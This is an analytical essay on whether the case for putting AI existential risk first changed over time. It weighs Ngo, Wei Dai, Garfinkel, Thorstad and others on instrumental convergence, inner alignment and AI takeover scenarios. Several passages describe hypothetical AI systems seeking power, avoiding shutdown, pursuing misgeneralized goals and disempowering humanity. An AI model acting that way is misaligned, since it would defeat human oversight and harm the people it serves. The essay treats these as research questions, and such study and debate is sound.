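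Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a series of arguments, and half of those who hear each round find it good enough to continue. After three rounds, 125 are left. If the arguments were better and 80% continued each time, 512 would be left. In both cases everyone who remains has found every round persuasive, so we can't tell from their agreement which case we are in. Knowing how many people left would help, but nobody keeps track of them.

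The model makes replacement arguments look worse in one respect. Most people who found the 2014 argument weak and lost interest were not around to judge the 2019 arguments. Many of those who did judge them had already accepted the conclusion on other grounds, so their approval is weaker evidence than a fresh audience's would be.

Trammell supported the model with a comparison to other movements, arguing that most of the people who best know the case for treating environmentalism or campaign finance reform as the world's most important cause are presumably members of those movements. A commenter doubted this because most members of other movements have never explicitly asked whether their cause is the most important, while effective altruists deliberately look for the most important causes.

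Another commenter disputed the model itself, arguing that if a claim is false, people who keep listening should eventually reach the weaker arguments and the counterarguments, and lose confidence. They might even end up with more accurate beliefs than those who left early. I think this is right as long as the listeners hear the counterarguments and would recognize a good one. A third commenter imagined a society in which half the people accept only arguments from probability and the other half accept only arguments from scripture. The well-read members of the first group worry about AI, and those of the second worry about judgment day. More reading wouldn't change either group's mind, because each has good arguments by its own standards.

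There is also some evidence that people can reject the early arguments and stay in the field. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of an alignment research newsletter, summarizes conversations AI Impacts held with four researchers, including the newsletter's writer. All four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. But AI Impacts had picked them for their optimism, so the sample doesn't show how many others left. Someone who rejects the traditional arguments but stays is also closer to the pattern Ngo warned about than to the one Trammell described. However, the four were also optimistic that people would solve the problem, which is what we would expect if their doubts about the arguments had affected their other beliefs.

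Garfinkel has described a similar filter that works on risks instead of people. He noticed that the existential risks that worry specialists most tend to be the hardest to analyze. When we first hear of a possible threat, we might reasonably give it a 10% chance of leading to disaster by default. If we could then find out for certain, there would be a 90% chance that we could stop worrying about it. So most of the risks we can study drop in priority, while those we can't study stay at 10%.

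This needn't be a mistake, since 10% may be the right credence for a risk that nobody has been able to analyze. It would be a mistake if first impressions are too pessimistic. We could check by looking at the risks that people have been able to analyze. If far fewer than one in ten turned out to be as bad as feared, we should lower our estimates for the rest.

If Trammell's model is right, agreement among people who know the arguments isn't much of a reason to believe the AI-first conclusion, and anyone who was relying on that agreement should become less confident. But losing a reason to believe the conclusion isn't evidence that it's false. For that, we would need to hear from the people who left and find that they had good objections to the arguments as a whole. One commenter pointed out that many of them may have heard only about the intelligence explosion, in which case their departure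 is little evidence about the other arguments.

### A fear from 1879

If people held the conclusion long before they had their present arguments, those arguments may not be what supports it. Gross (2025), in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, reprinted a chapter from George Eliot's last book that set off a dispute on this point. Eliot's narrator, Theophrastus, sees a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the bad ones, and he begins to fear that machines will take over intellectual work too. Once they can repair and reproduce themselves, he says, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". His friend Trost answers that machines depend on people and always will. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) finds the general idea even earlier, in Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator wonders at machines that make machines.

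One commenter on *AI Doomerism in 1879* argued that if a novelist could foresee the core worry in 1879, the worry can't really rest on technical facts about modern AI. It might instead come from a feeling that artificial life is bad and biological life is good. When others objected, the commenter explained that the argument was aimed at people who think disaster is probable, not those who think it merely possible, since anyone in the nineteenth century could have seen that it was possible. But if the main reasons for calling it probable were also available then, the disagreement between believers and doubters isn't really about the details of how companies train AI systems.

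A respondent compared this argument to saying that the Wright brothers' confidence in their airplane couldn't have rested on engineering because Leonardo da Vinci had also believed in flying machines. The respondent thought anyone should start by taking seriously the idea that something smarter than humans might act against us, then adjust as they learn about real systems. Another participant thought that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had mostly changed people's minds about how soon AGI would arrive, and that their reasons for fearing it could have stayed the same.

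The original commenter proposed a way to tell which beliefs a person's concern depends on. If someone would have given a 5% chance of catastrophe on nineteenth-century reasoning alone and gives 95% after studying deep learning, their concern comes mainly from deep learning, which would not be the case if they would have said 95% anyway. The commenter believed that Yudkowsky began to argue for a high probability only around the time deep learning emerged, and others replied that his arguments were much older. Both can be true, because someone can keep the same argument for years while growing more confident in it.

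The chapter is weak support for the commenter's case anyway. Theophrastus says of his premises, "Nobody really holds them." Helen Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence: George Eliot, Ernst Kapp, and the Projections of Character*, reads the chapter as a parody in which neither man reasons well. Theophrastus jumps from unknowable future developments to a firm statement of what must follow. So Eliot may have been mocking the same leap from possible to probable that the commenter complained about.

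Theophrastus also tells a gradual story, in which machines slowly take over the work and people weaken because they have less and less to do. This is closer to the arguments that gained ground after 2018 than to the sudden-takeover argument of 2014. If the supposed replacement is a century older than the argument it replaced, it is harder to believe that somebody invented it to rescue the conclusion.

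The fear's age doesn't make it unsound, so a critic who cites that age as evidence against the AI-first conclusion would have to show that the intuition behind the fear is unreliable, perhaps because people have felt the same way about many other inventions and been wrong. Theophrastus was looking "a thousand years or so" ahead, so a century and a half without his fear coming true doesn't refute him. The chapter also isn't about priorities. The AI-first conclusion recommends spending money to prevent what Theophrastus fears, and he never suggests that.

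### A conclusion that suits its holders

The accusation about motives that Ngo softened had appeared in a blunter form four years earlier. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, attended the movement's 2015 conference on Google's campus in California and wrote in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) that he had come away worried. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quoted his main charge, that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members". Matthews added, acknowledging that he risked overgeneralizing, that the computer science majors had convinced each other that computer science research was the best way to save the world.

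Matthews's charge, that programmers favor AI risk because it makes their own skills important, resembles the example of Oliver and the opera. Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, replied that Matthews had the history wrong. The early believers were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers, and many computer scientists were persuaded later. Wiblin was studying genetics and economics when he first became worried. If he is right, the people whose skills the conclusion made most important were not the first to reach it. His reply is less effective against a broader version of the charge, since mathematicians and philosophers may also like to hear that the world needs hard abstract thinking.

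Matthews's own account also contains some tension. He wrote that effective altruism had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty and was turning into a way to fund AI research. Members who made that shift changed their conclusion when they put AI first, so they can't have settled on it before they started reasoning. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, several members replied that questioning received wisdom had always been part of the movement. Matthews could answer that people who start with a different view can still drift toward a convenient conclusion, and that he was objecting to the direction of the drift.

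The later change in arguments allows a partial test of Matthews's charge that wasn't possible in 2015. If the conclusion survived because it gave computer scientists important work, we would expect the new arguments to call for computer science too. Some do, but the arguments about war, coups and the erosion of human values call at least as much for lawyers, diplomats and political scientists. That counts against the narrow version of the charge, but it doesn't rule out an interest in keeping the field going, whatever kind of work it does. By 2022, in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force*, Matthews was describing a "multi-billion-dollar complex" with political ambitions, and people in a movement of that size have jobs and reputations to protect.

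Matthews had also criticized a calculation that could support the same conclusion without self-interest. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply on the blog Slate Star Codex, recounts Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold about $10^{52}$ human lives of 100 years each. If that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is still $10^{50}$, so reducing the probability of extinction by one part in $10^{40}$ would be worth ten billion lives. Someone who accepts this calculation will keep ranking existential risks above poverty after almost any loss of confidence in a particular argument, whatever they studied at university. But the calculation doesn't determine which existential risk to put first, so it can't explain a preference for AI over engineered pandemics.

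Even if Matthews was right about the members' interests, that would mainly be a reason to discount their enthusiasm. To get evidence about the conclusion itself, we would need to compare people who had studied the same arguments equally closely but stood to gain different amounts from accepting them. If those with nothing to gain usually put another cause first, we would have a reason to do the same. Wiblin's history of the early believers is a first step toward that comparison, but it covers only people who were persuaded.

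## The view that the change is ordinary learning

Wei Dai's objection to Ngo's warning was a historical claim that we can partly check. He thought many of the "new" arguments had come up in early discussions, and that people later failed to write them up clearly or gave them less emphasis. He didn't deny that the published case had changed, but if he was right, nobody had to look for replacements when the classic argument began to look weak.

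### What the early texts contain

Wei Dai cited coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He thought it reflected the worry Ngo called human safety, that no person can safely be trusted with absolute power. The text supports this reading. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) called the programmers of such an AI "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and asked what would happen if even the wisest human minds weren't wise enough. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called this the first, last and middle thing he says about "Friendly AI", his term for AI that is safe and benevolent.

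But he didn't treat it as the main danger. In 2004 he thought most people careless enough to give an AI foolish values would also botch the engineering, and that the result would kill everyone. He treated programmers' fallibility more as a constraint on his design than as a separate reason to put AI first.

Wei Dai also cited the SysOp scenario. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a Sysop as a superintelligent AI that would manage the physical world much as system software manages a computer. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would grant almost any request, but not one to kill someone. Proposing such an enforcer implies expecting that powerful beings might attack each other even after someone had built a safe AI, so a concern about misuse and conflict existed by 2001. But Yudkowsky used the idea to reassure people. In *Re: The Politics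 of Dancing* (2001), a mailing-list message, he mentioned a possible war among transhumans, then explained that the Sysop idea let him say there were no known unsolvable problems on the way to greater-than-human intelligence.

Wei Dai's last example was competition among AIs. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the classic literature almost always assumed that one AI would end up in complete control. Wei Dai says that early writers, himself included, focused on this outcome partly because they feared that competition among many AIs would end badly whatever anyone did.

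In 2004, Bostrom described his fear that beings devoted entirely to surviving and reproducing would outcompete those that put any resources into making the world better. According to *Utopia in the Fog*, he thought a "singleton", a single authority at the top, could stop them.

Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, asked in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001) what stable outcome there could be except "Sysop or total death", given that billions of people would have AI and nanotechnology. Anders Sandberg, who was arguing with him, thought countermeasures would develop alongside the threats. Atkins then mentioned that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier. This fits Wei Dai's account well, since people at the institute still held a view that its website no longer presented.

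Wei Dai's own early message supports his case less. In *RE: Post Singularity Earth* (2002), he listed four possible outcomes: a singleton, a harmonious group of AIs, violent competition and non-violent competition. He said he had seen no convincing argument that any was more likely than the others, and he didn't say that competition would be a disaster. These early texts are also about wars and replicators, whereas Ngo's prosaic alignment argument is about companies that skip safety work to keep up with rivals.

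Neither side mentioned that in *The Plan to Singularity*, from around 2000, Yudkowsky named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and AI as the best candidate for getting humanity safely past such dangers. Worries about misuse were then a reason to build AI. A defender can point out that Yudkowsky later gave up his optimism about AI, which someone who had fixed the conclusion in advance wouldn't do. A critic can answer that his belief that AI was the most important thing to work on survived this reversal. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he said he had chosen a career in AI as "the one thing in the entire world that most needed doing".

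Garfinkel's criticism of the classic arguments drew a similar historical complaint. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, mostly an 80-minute video, claims that several of the arguments he criticizes don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in the "Foom" debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. That debate was about how suddenly AI would advance. If the claim is right, the field abandoned less than Garfinkel's listeners would think. His interviewer responded with links to essays and slides that set out the arguments more carefully, but conceded that the slides might also lack close analysis of the original texts.

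### How much change to expect

Wei Dai accepted that, besides the shift in emphasis, some newcomers had rejected the old arguments and some early proponents had changed their minds. But he thought this was no more revision than we should expect in a field that really was important.

Ngo answered that he had found more change than he'd thought there was. His opinion of the original arguments had fallen from, say, "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and his confidence in the importance of AI safety had fallen slightly with it. Wei Dai agreed that someone surprised in this way should become less confident. So even if the change was ordinary learning, people may have learned that the case was weaker than it looked.

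The commenter Vaniver explained one of the shifts without assuming a loss of confidence. If an AI needs 500 separate abilities to take over the world, people probably can't build them all, so the scenario requires a machine that improves itself to gain the rest. If it needs only five, people can build them directly. Vaniver thought successes with narrow AI had made the direct route more convincing, so writers no longer needed the intelligence explosion. On this account, they dropped a premise because of engineering progress, and the case for danger came to rest on fewer assumptions.

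### A core without the leap

Someone who really changed arguments may still have kept the part that mattered. Sammy Martin made this point to Garfinkel in a written discussion of the podcast. Martin thought the classic arguments rested on three sound abstract claims: a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis); agents with very different goals will find the same things useful, such as resources and not being switched off (instrumental convergence); and progress will eventually become very fast.

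In Martin's view, early writers applied these claims too literally, for example by assuming that fast progress had to be sudden and occur in one system. Later writers kept the claims and added the premises that connect them to real AI. He compared this to the early years of a science, when researchers gradually fill in a vague picture. He even thought the change should raise our confidence that people had got some basic issues right since the 2000s.

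Garfinkel's simpler core argument was that if we create AI systems that are more powerful than we are, and their goals diverge from ours, we won't be able to stop them from doing things we don't want. He added that subtle but important divergences might be hard to rule out. He thought the classic arguments and Christiano's *What failure looks like* shared this core, and he didn't count a sudden leap as part of it. In the interview, he had compared the situation to a flawed mathematical proof, where the exact argument fails but someone may be able to repair it by removing or replacing an assumption.

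Ngo reached a similar position. In a note he later added to *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, he said he now saw dangerous maximizers, target loading, prosaic alignment and the stronger version of the large-impacts argument as facets of a single "second species" argument. According to that argument, humans control the world because of their intelligence, so we should expect much more intelligent entities to control our future unless we find a reliable way to prevent it. Before the 2019 conference, he had also seen the arguments he knew as facets of one idea. He then distinguished six arguments and later merged most of them again.

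The merger left out human safety, which Ngo no longer really thought of as an AI safety problem. He also left out misuse, which would be hard to fit in because an AI that helps its owner seize power has the goals its owner wants.

Gradual disempowerment is a borderline case. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe people permanently losing control, but they locate the problem in whole economies and states and think it calls for substantially different research and policy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, treats them as a new class, distinct from the usual accounts of sudden takeover.

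The shared core is therefore a good defense for someone who moved from Bostrom's argument to Christiano's, but no defense for someone who moved to the argument about coups. That person needs to have accepted the coup argument all along, or to have learned something new.

### Whether inner alignment is a refinement

The LessWrong commenters' disagreement about inner alignment became more pressing when language models turned out to be good at working out what people want.

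Matthew Barnett sketched the resulting dispute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky had written a parable about a genie who, asked to get your mother out of a burning building, throws her out of it. Many readers took this to mean that giving a machine common sense would be very hard. GPT-4 seemed to have plenty, so they thought that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) should become more optimistic. In Barnett's sketch, MIRI's side replies that the genie always understood but didn't care, and that the hard part was always inner alignment.

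Barnett believed that MIRI had counted specifying human values, in a form a machine could use, as an important unsolved part of the problem, and that language models had come close to solving that part. He stressed that he wasn't accusing MIRI of having thought AIs wouldn't understand human values.

Yudkowsky's 2004 text partly supports each side. He divided the work into keeping an AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and designing a framework that doesn't wipe out humanity. He called the last the hard part and put choosing the goal about midway in difficulty. So he did count specifying good values as a problem, as Barnett says, but not as the hardest one. One of his examples of the hard part was an AI that learns from the task of making humans smile and ends up wanting to cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

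This is clearly a precursor of inner alignment, but it doesn't yet distinguish a badly chosen training target from a good target that the system learns wrongly. Later researchers drew that distinction and then found cases in experiments, which makes this old worry a good example of refinement. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

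A refinement can still require a loss of confidence. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that people will fail to specify good values and, independently, a 30% chance that they will fail to instill them. The chance of at least one failure is 51%. If language models then solve the first problem, the figure should drop to 30%. Someone who still says 51% needs new evidence that failure on the second problem is more likely than they thought, or needs to show that the first contributed little to their estimate. Barnett and MIRI were in effect arguing about how much the first problem had contributed, which a parable about a genie doesn't settle.

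### Nuclear weapons before the bomb

Beth Barnes's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that people can give many different reasons for worrying about a real danger before anyone understands it well. Ngo listed four worries that people could have had in advance: that states might use the weapons deliberately, that someone might set them off by accident, that the chain reaction might be much larger than expected, and that the weapons might destabilize politics.

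The comparison is more useful than it first seems because the worry about the chain reaction was wrong. Before the first test, people on the Manhattan Project took seriously the possibility that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *Creating Friendly AI* recounts that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller later published calculations showing that this couldn't happen. Anyone who had feared the bomb mainly for that reason lost their best argument but still had good reason to be afraid. A commenter on Ngo's post added that nuclear winter, one of the worst dangers we now know of, was unpredictable at the time. The concern was therefore justified throughout, even though some of the early reasons for it were wrong and a major one was discovered only later.

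We know this only because we know the outcome. People may also have had four reasons to fear some technology that turned out to be harmless, and at the time the two cases would have looked much the same. To learn how often a changing set of reasons points to a real danger, we would have to count the false alarms too.

The analogy is also loose. States build nuclear weapons to destroy things, while the main arguments about misaligned AI concern accidents, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. And a person in the 1930s could have been right to worry about nuclear weapons but wrong to think they were the world's top priority.

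### How much a general core can support

The same commenter thought that all the AI arguments could be reduced to the single argument that AI is a new technology which could create many different catastrophic risks. That argument doesn't depend on the details, but it also gives almost no indication of how likely a catastrophe is.

Garfinkel made a similar point about two more specific theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. He told Martin that he didn't think either was incorrect, but that they were "not nearly sufficient to establish a high level of risk", although many presentations had treated them as nearly sufficient. He thought a third thesis, rapid progress, might be false. Yudkowsky and Hanson had both assumed that growth would speed up, but the classic argument also required the speed-up to be sudden, extreme and confined to one place. If it won't be, the argument had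 a mistaken premise as well as a missing one.

Thorstad has since worked out the gap in more detail. He separates three claims that people run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- **Goal realization.** Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

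Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs to show that an AI would do serious harm to get what helps it achieve its goals, and he thinks its defenders have mostly argued that such things would be useful to it.

The idea that an AI's goals might "differ from ours" is similarly loose. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. It is easy to believe that AI systems will be misaligned in that sense, but much harder to show that they will be misaligned enough to disempower everyone.

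Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to close part of the gap by proving that, in certain simple models, most ways of assigning value to outcomes favor keeping options open and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents will go there. Accepting that conclusion would give us an easy way to make AI harmless. But if we think a sophisticated agent would see through the trick, then counting possible values doesn't tell us much about what real agents will do. Thorstad concludes, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that nobody can derive dangerous power-seeking without substantive assumptions about AI systems and how people train them.

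Those assumptions are the details that keep changing. Suppose the core is certainly true, and catastrophe requires three further events. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 51%. If each has a 40% chance, it is about 6%. The core is the same in both cases, so its survival is not evidence for one figure over the other.

A defender can fairly answer that language models have changed what we should assume about an AI's understanding, but not necessarily about its motives. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. In Barnett's sketch, MIRI's side had already declined to accept this kind of evidence, because a system can know the right answer without being motivated to act on it. But this answer relies on a specific claim about how training shapes motives, and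 that claim needs its own evidence.

Garfinkel also said he expected to keep feeling that there was something to his version of the core intuition even if the newer arguments for it turned out to have major problems too. He may have noticed something real that nobody has yet put into a good argument. But someone whose conclusion never depended on the arguments would also expect to keep the intuition if those arguments failed.

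### Found early or built afterward

The most useful evidence would be dated statements of the core from people who didn't yet have a failed argument to repair, and some exist. In a 2012 paper on machine ethics, Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that an AI could become too powerful for us to stop it from achieving its goals, which could be disastrous if those goals differ from ours. But in their account the AI gains that power through an intelligence explosion, so the passage doesn't show that they would have kept the conclusion without one.

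A list of premises that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan in 2016 comes closer. Yudkowsky wrote, as quoted on Econlib, that AIs might gain capability very rapidly, or achieve large absolute differences in capability, "or some mixture of the two". He thus made suddenness optional two years before AI Impacts and Christiano published their criticisms, although Hanson had been attacking it since 2008. Caplan's response shows the drawback of this flexibility. He disagreed "in spirit", but said that, taken literally, each of Yudkowsky's scenarios was a "possibility", and he wished Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame.

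Those numbers would have helped here as well. If someone had written in 2012 that they put the chance of catastrophe at 40% with an intelligence explosion and 30% without one, we would know that most of their belief already rested on the core. If they had written 40% and 2%, and now say 30% without an explosion, they must have acquired new reasons since, and we could ask what those were.

Seeing which arguments people refuse to include would also help. A core that someone builds afterward to protect the conclusion can stretch to cover whatever argument is currently popular, as the core about a risky new technology does. Ngo's core didn't stretch that far, since he left out misuse and set aside human safety, although both would have added to the case for working on AI.

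## The view that the priority survives with less confidence

Ben Garfinkel came to AI risk through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but later gave up much of its central argument. He guessed that his credence in an existential accident had fallen about tenfold, yet he still ranked AI work very highly.

He set out his doubts in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. He called the pattern that Ngo warned about shortly afterwards "justification drift" and compared it to a check-engine light. When someone asked whether he had seen any drift, he gave himself as an example. He had started out worried about accidents and now gave relatively more weight to the danger that AI would destabilize the world and lead to war. He thought the shift might have been sensible but still counted it as something of a warning sign.

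### A proof with a gap in it

Garfinkel's comparison with a flawed mathematical proof comes from *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview that 80,000 Hours released about a year after recording it. A reader of the proof finds an assumption that looks wrong and, elsewhere, a conclusion that doesn't clearly follow from the previous lines. The theorem may still be true, but it remains unproven until someone repairs the proof.

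Garfinkel doubted the assumption of a sudden jump in capability. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), he said that the older writing imagined a program that rewrites its own code and instantly gets better at rewriting it. Modern systems improve mostly through long training runs on large amounts of data and computing power, so better code doesn't immediately make them more capable. This criticism doesn't apply to the feedback loop that Forethought described in 2025, which relies on automated research and doesn't need instant rewriting.

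The missing steps were between the AI systems that are possible and the ones people will build. Like Thorstad, Garfinkel thought counting possible goals doesn't tell us what real systems will do. He noted that most possible designs for an airliner have at least one window open, but nobody was likely to build one. He also imagined training a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track. Most of the journeys the train might "want" to make go past the fork. Adding a million more forks beyond it would increase that majority without making the training any harder. He thought someone might be able to supply the missing steps, and in 2023 he said people had made some progress.

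Garfinkel had more sympathy for the newer arguments, but complained in the 2020 interview that many of them amounted to "a couple of blog posts". If the whole case rested on those, he wouldn't feel comfortable asking people to give millions of dollars or change careers, as many were already doing. His example was Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The economist Robin Hanson had read it as a version of a familiar problem, in which we hire a doctor or mechanic whose interests differ from ours, except that here we "hire" an AI far smarter than we are. Hanson objected that nothing in the economic research on this problem suggests that smarter agents make it worse. Christiano replied, but the discussion didn't go much further. Garfinkel wanted someone to go through that research and settle whether Hanson had described the argument correctly.

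The complaint about length is much weaker now that Carlsmith, Kulveit and others have written up newer arguments in detail, though this does not show that the arguments succeed.

### What he still recommended

When Lempel asked how much less weight he gave the argument than a year and a half earlier, Garfinkel said "probably a lot less" and suggested the tenfold figure. His concern about other ways AI could affect the long-run future had risen, but not by enough to make up the difference. His remaining worry about accidents rested on the very general argument that AI systems already have safety problems, future systems will probably be much more powerful, and the danger may grow with their power.

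He kept AI near the top partly because the alternatives weren't very strong either. In 2018 he said he knew of no cause that was a sure way to improve the long-run future. AI safety and governance at least offered plausible ways to help, which put them "head and shoulders above most areas". They were also extremely neglected, with probably fewer than a hundred people working on them with the very long term in mind. He still favored AI, but hesitantly, calling it "probably or possibly still the most promising area".

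His career advice was more cautious than one might expect from the ranking. He thought a machine-learning researcher who cared about the long term would do well to work on alignment. But he wouldn't urge someone to switch to AI if they had a strong interest in biology and were leaning towards work on pandemics. He worried that effective altruists sometimes implied that AI was the most important problem by such a large margin that people should leave other good work for it.

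He later added a postscript saying he believed that making and marketing the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research. His doubts were about how AI compared with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but he thought society as a whole was obviously spending too little on AI safety and governance.

### His later estimates

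Garfinkel reviewed a draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and Carlsmith (2021) collected his comments with those of other reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith first got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of the report's six steps. Garfinkel's figures multiplied to 0.4%. In a comment on the reviews, he said this surprised him because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He suspected that splitting the argument into so many steps had lowered the answer.

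Small differences at each step can produce a gap that large. For example, six steps at a hypothetical 40% each multiply to 0.4%, while six at 52% each multiply to 2%. If Garfinkel's estimate could vary fivefold with the method he used, we shouldn't read much precision into the tenfold drop in it.

In 2023 he put the risk of catastrophe from unsafe AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage. He said estimates of 20% were not at all unusual among people working on the long-term effects of AI. He thought more scrutiny would probably make people less worried, but he saw perhaps a 10% chance that the arguments were very strong and only needed their gaps filled.

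This doesn't break the rule of conservation of expected evidence, because a small chance of a large rise can balance a large chance of a small fall. For example, with invented numbers, if he sees a 10% chance that the arguments will prove strong and take him to 40%, and a 90% chance that they will prove weak and take him to zero, his credence today should be 4%.

Garfinkel drew part of his reasoning from human evolution. Our ancestors often suffered for attacking others, though they sometimes gained by it, and most people now have an aversion to killing that isn't just fear of punishment. Developers can penalize violence in AI systems more consistently than evolution did in humans. But some people lack the aversion, and others have goals that nobody would have predicted from evolution, such as concern for digital minds in distant galaxies. He took a middle position on how reassuring this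 history is, between very worried people and very calm ones.

He thought some other harms from AI were more likely than a catastrophic accident. For example, he gave perhaps more than a 10% chance that democracy would suffer once machines could do police work and human labor had lost its value. He still thought that people concerned about AI's lasting effects should focus most on unsafe systems, because he could see how to reduce that risk. More people could work on safety and auditing, and companies could release systems less hastily. He didn't have a similar account of how to protect democracy.

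So accidents were again his main priority, this time because they seemed tractable rather than likely. He was applying a standard he had already used in 2018, which counts against calling this more justification drift. In the talk he had argued that a technology's importance isn't enough to make it a priority, and that people must also have leverage, meaning a way to make a lasting and foreseeable difference. The industrial revolution was hugely important, but it isn't clear that an Englishman in 1780 could have done much to improve its outcome.

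Garfinkel is now executive director of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, so he has a professional stake in the field. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he wrote that the key question was no longer whether AI would transform the world but what decision-makers could do to shape the transformation. He gave no probability of catastrophe. The change he described makes AI more important, but by the reasoning of his 2018 talk, it doesn't show that people have leverage over it.

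*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) rejects near-certainty and expresses unease about estimates as high as 80% by 2070, partly because people are more likely to discover and spread some arguments than others. It still treats the risk as important.

### How a cause can stay first

A cause can keep its top ranking after a large loss of confidence if its original lead was big enough. Suppose an extra year of work on AI looks 30 times as valuable as a year on the next-best cause, and all of that value comes from preventing one kind of catastrophe. If the probability of that catastrophe falls tenfold and nothing else changes, the value of the work also falls tenfold, but it is still three times as valuable as work on the other cause. If AI's original lead had been only fivefold, the same drop would make AI work half as valuable as work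 on the other cause.

The result is less simple if AI matters for several reasons. Suppose the fivefold lead consists of four units of value from preventing accidents and one from everything else. If the accident part falls to 0.4 and the rest doubles to 2, AI work is worth 2.4 units, about half what it was, but AI still ranks first. Garfinkel reported this pattern, with his other concerns rising but not enough to make up for the fall.

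A fixed ranking is therefore poor evidence that someone's confidence hasn't changed. Decisions that depend on the size of the lead are better evidence. Suppose a biologist would be five times as effective working on pandemics as on AI. She should switch to AI if it leads by 30 to one, but not if it leads by three to one. Garfinkel thought that interest, skills and contacts could greatly multiply what a person achieves. His reluctance to urge people to switch is what we would expect if his lower confidence had affected his advice.

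A cause's lead can also shrink because the cause becomes less neglected. Garfinkel thought AI was so neglected in 2017 that effective altruists might have given it about the right amount of attention despite serious mistakes in their reasoning. In 2018 he counted fewer than a hundred people in the field worldwide, but by 2025 GovAI's three-month fellowship program alone had 74. Someone who put AI first because hardly anyone was working on it should now give that reason less weight.

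### When no probability could change the ranking

A very large lead would explain why a ranking stays stable, but it would also make that stability uninformative. If AI led by a million to one, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe could fall by a factor of 100,000 and AI would still rank first. Its supporters couldn't cite its long-held first place as evidence that the case had survived criticism, because no realistic criticism of the probability could have changed the ranking. Bostrom's estimate of the number of future lives can give AI a lead this large over global poverty, but not over other existential risks.

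Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has a 3% chance of ending humanity and engineered pandemics have a 1% chance, and that an extra year of work would reduce either risk by the same proportion. The same number of future lives is at stake in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A year of work on AI is then worth three times as much as a year on pandemics. If the probability for AI fell tenfold, to 0.3%, it would be worth less than a third as much.

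Garfinkel made comparisons of this kind, and he didn't think AI's place was secure. He could set a rough lower bound on the risk from nuclear war, because a war was plausible within a century and it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover from one. He found it difficult to set a similar bound for AI, so better analysis could in principle reduce its estimated risk enough to put another cause first.

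Some arguments for AI safety don't depend on the exact probability. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues that uncertainty calls for caution and research when the stakes are high, and challenges people who would ignore a non-negligible risk. This is a good reply to someone who thinks we should do nothing about AI. But if both 1% and 20% count as non-negligible, the argument supports some work on AI in either case and doesn't establish whether AI should come first. Garfinkel thought that the size of the bet on AI should depend on the strength of the arguments. Someone who agrees should be able to say roughly how low their credence would have to go before they put another cause first.

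### General reasons and specific work

Some effective altruists have noticed a different problem with relying on a general argument. Suppose a researcher tells a newcomer that AI will probably transform the world this century, so it is important to help shape how AI develops. The newcomer agrees and starts to worry about military AI. The researcher then tells them to work on training AI systems from human feedback, so that they don't pursue unintended goals. The newcomer has heard no reason to think this is more useful than campaigning against military AI. The researcher persuaded them with a claim that is easy to accept, but the recommended work depends on a more specific and disputable one.

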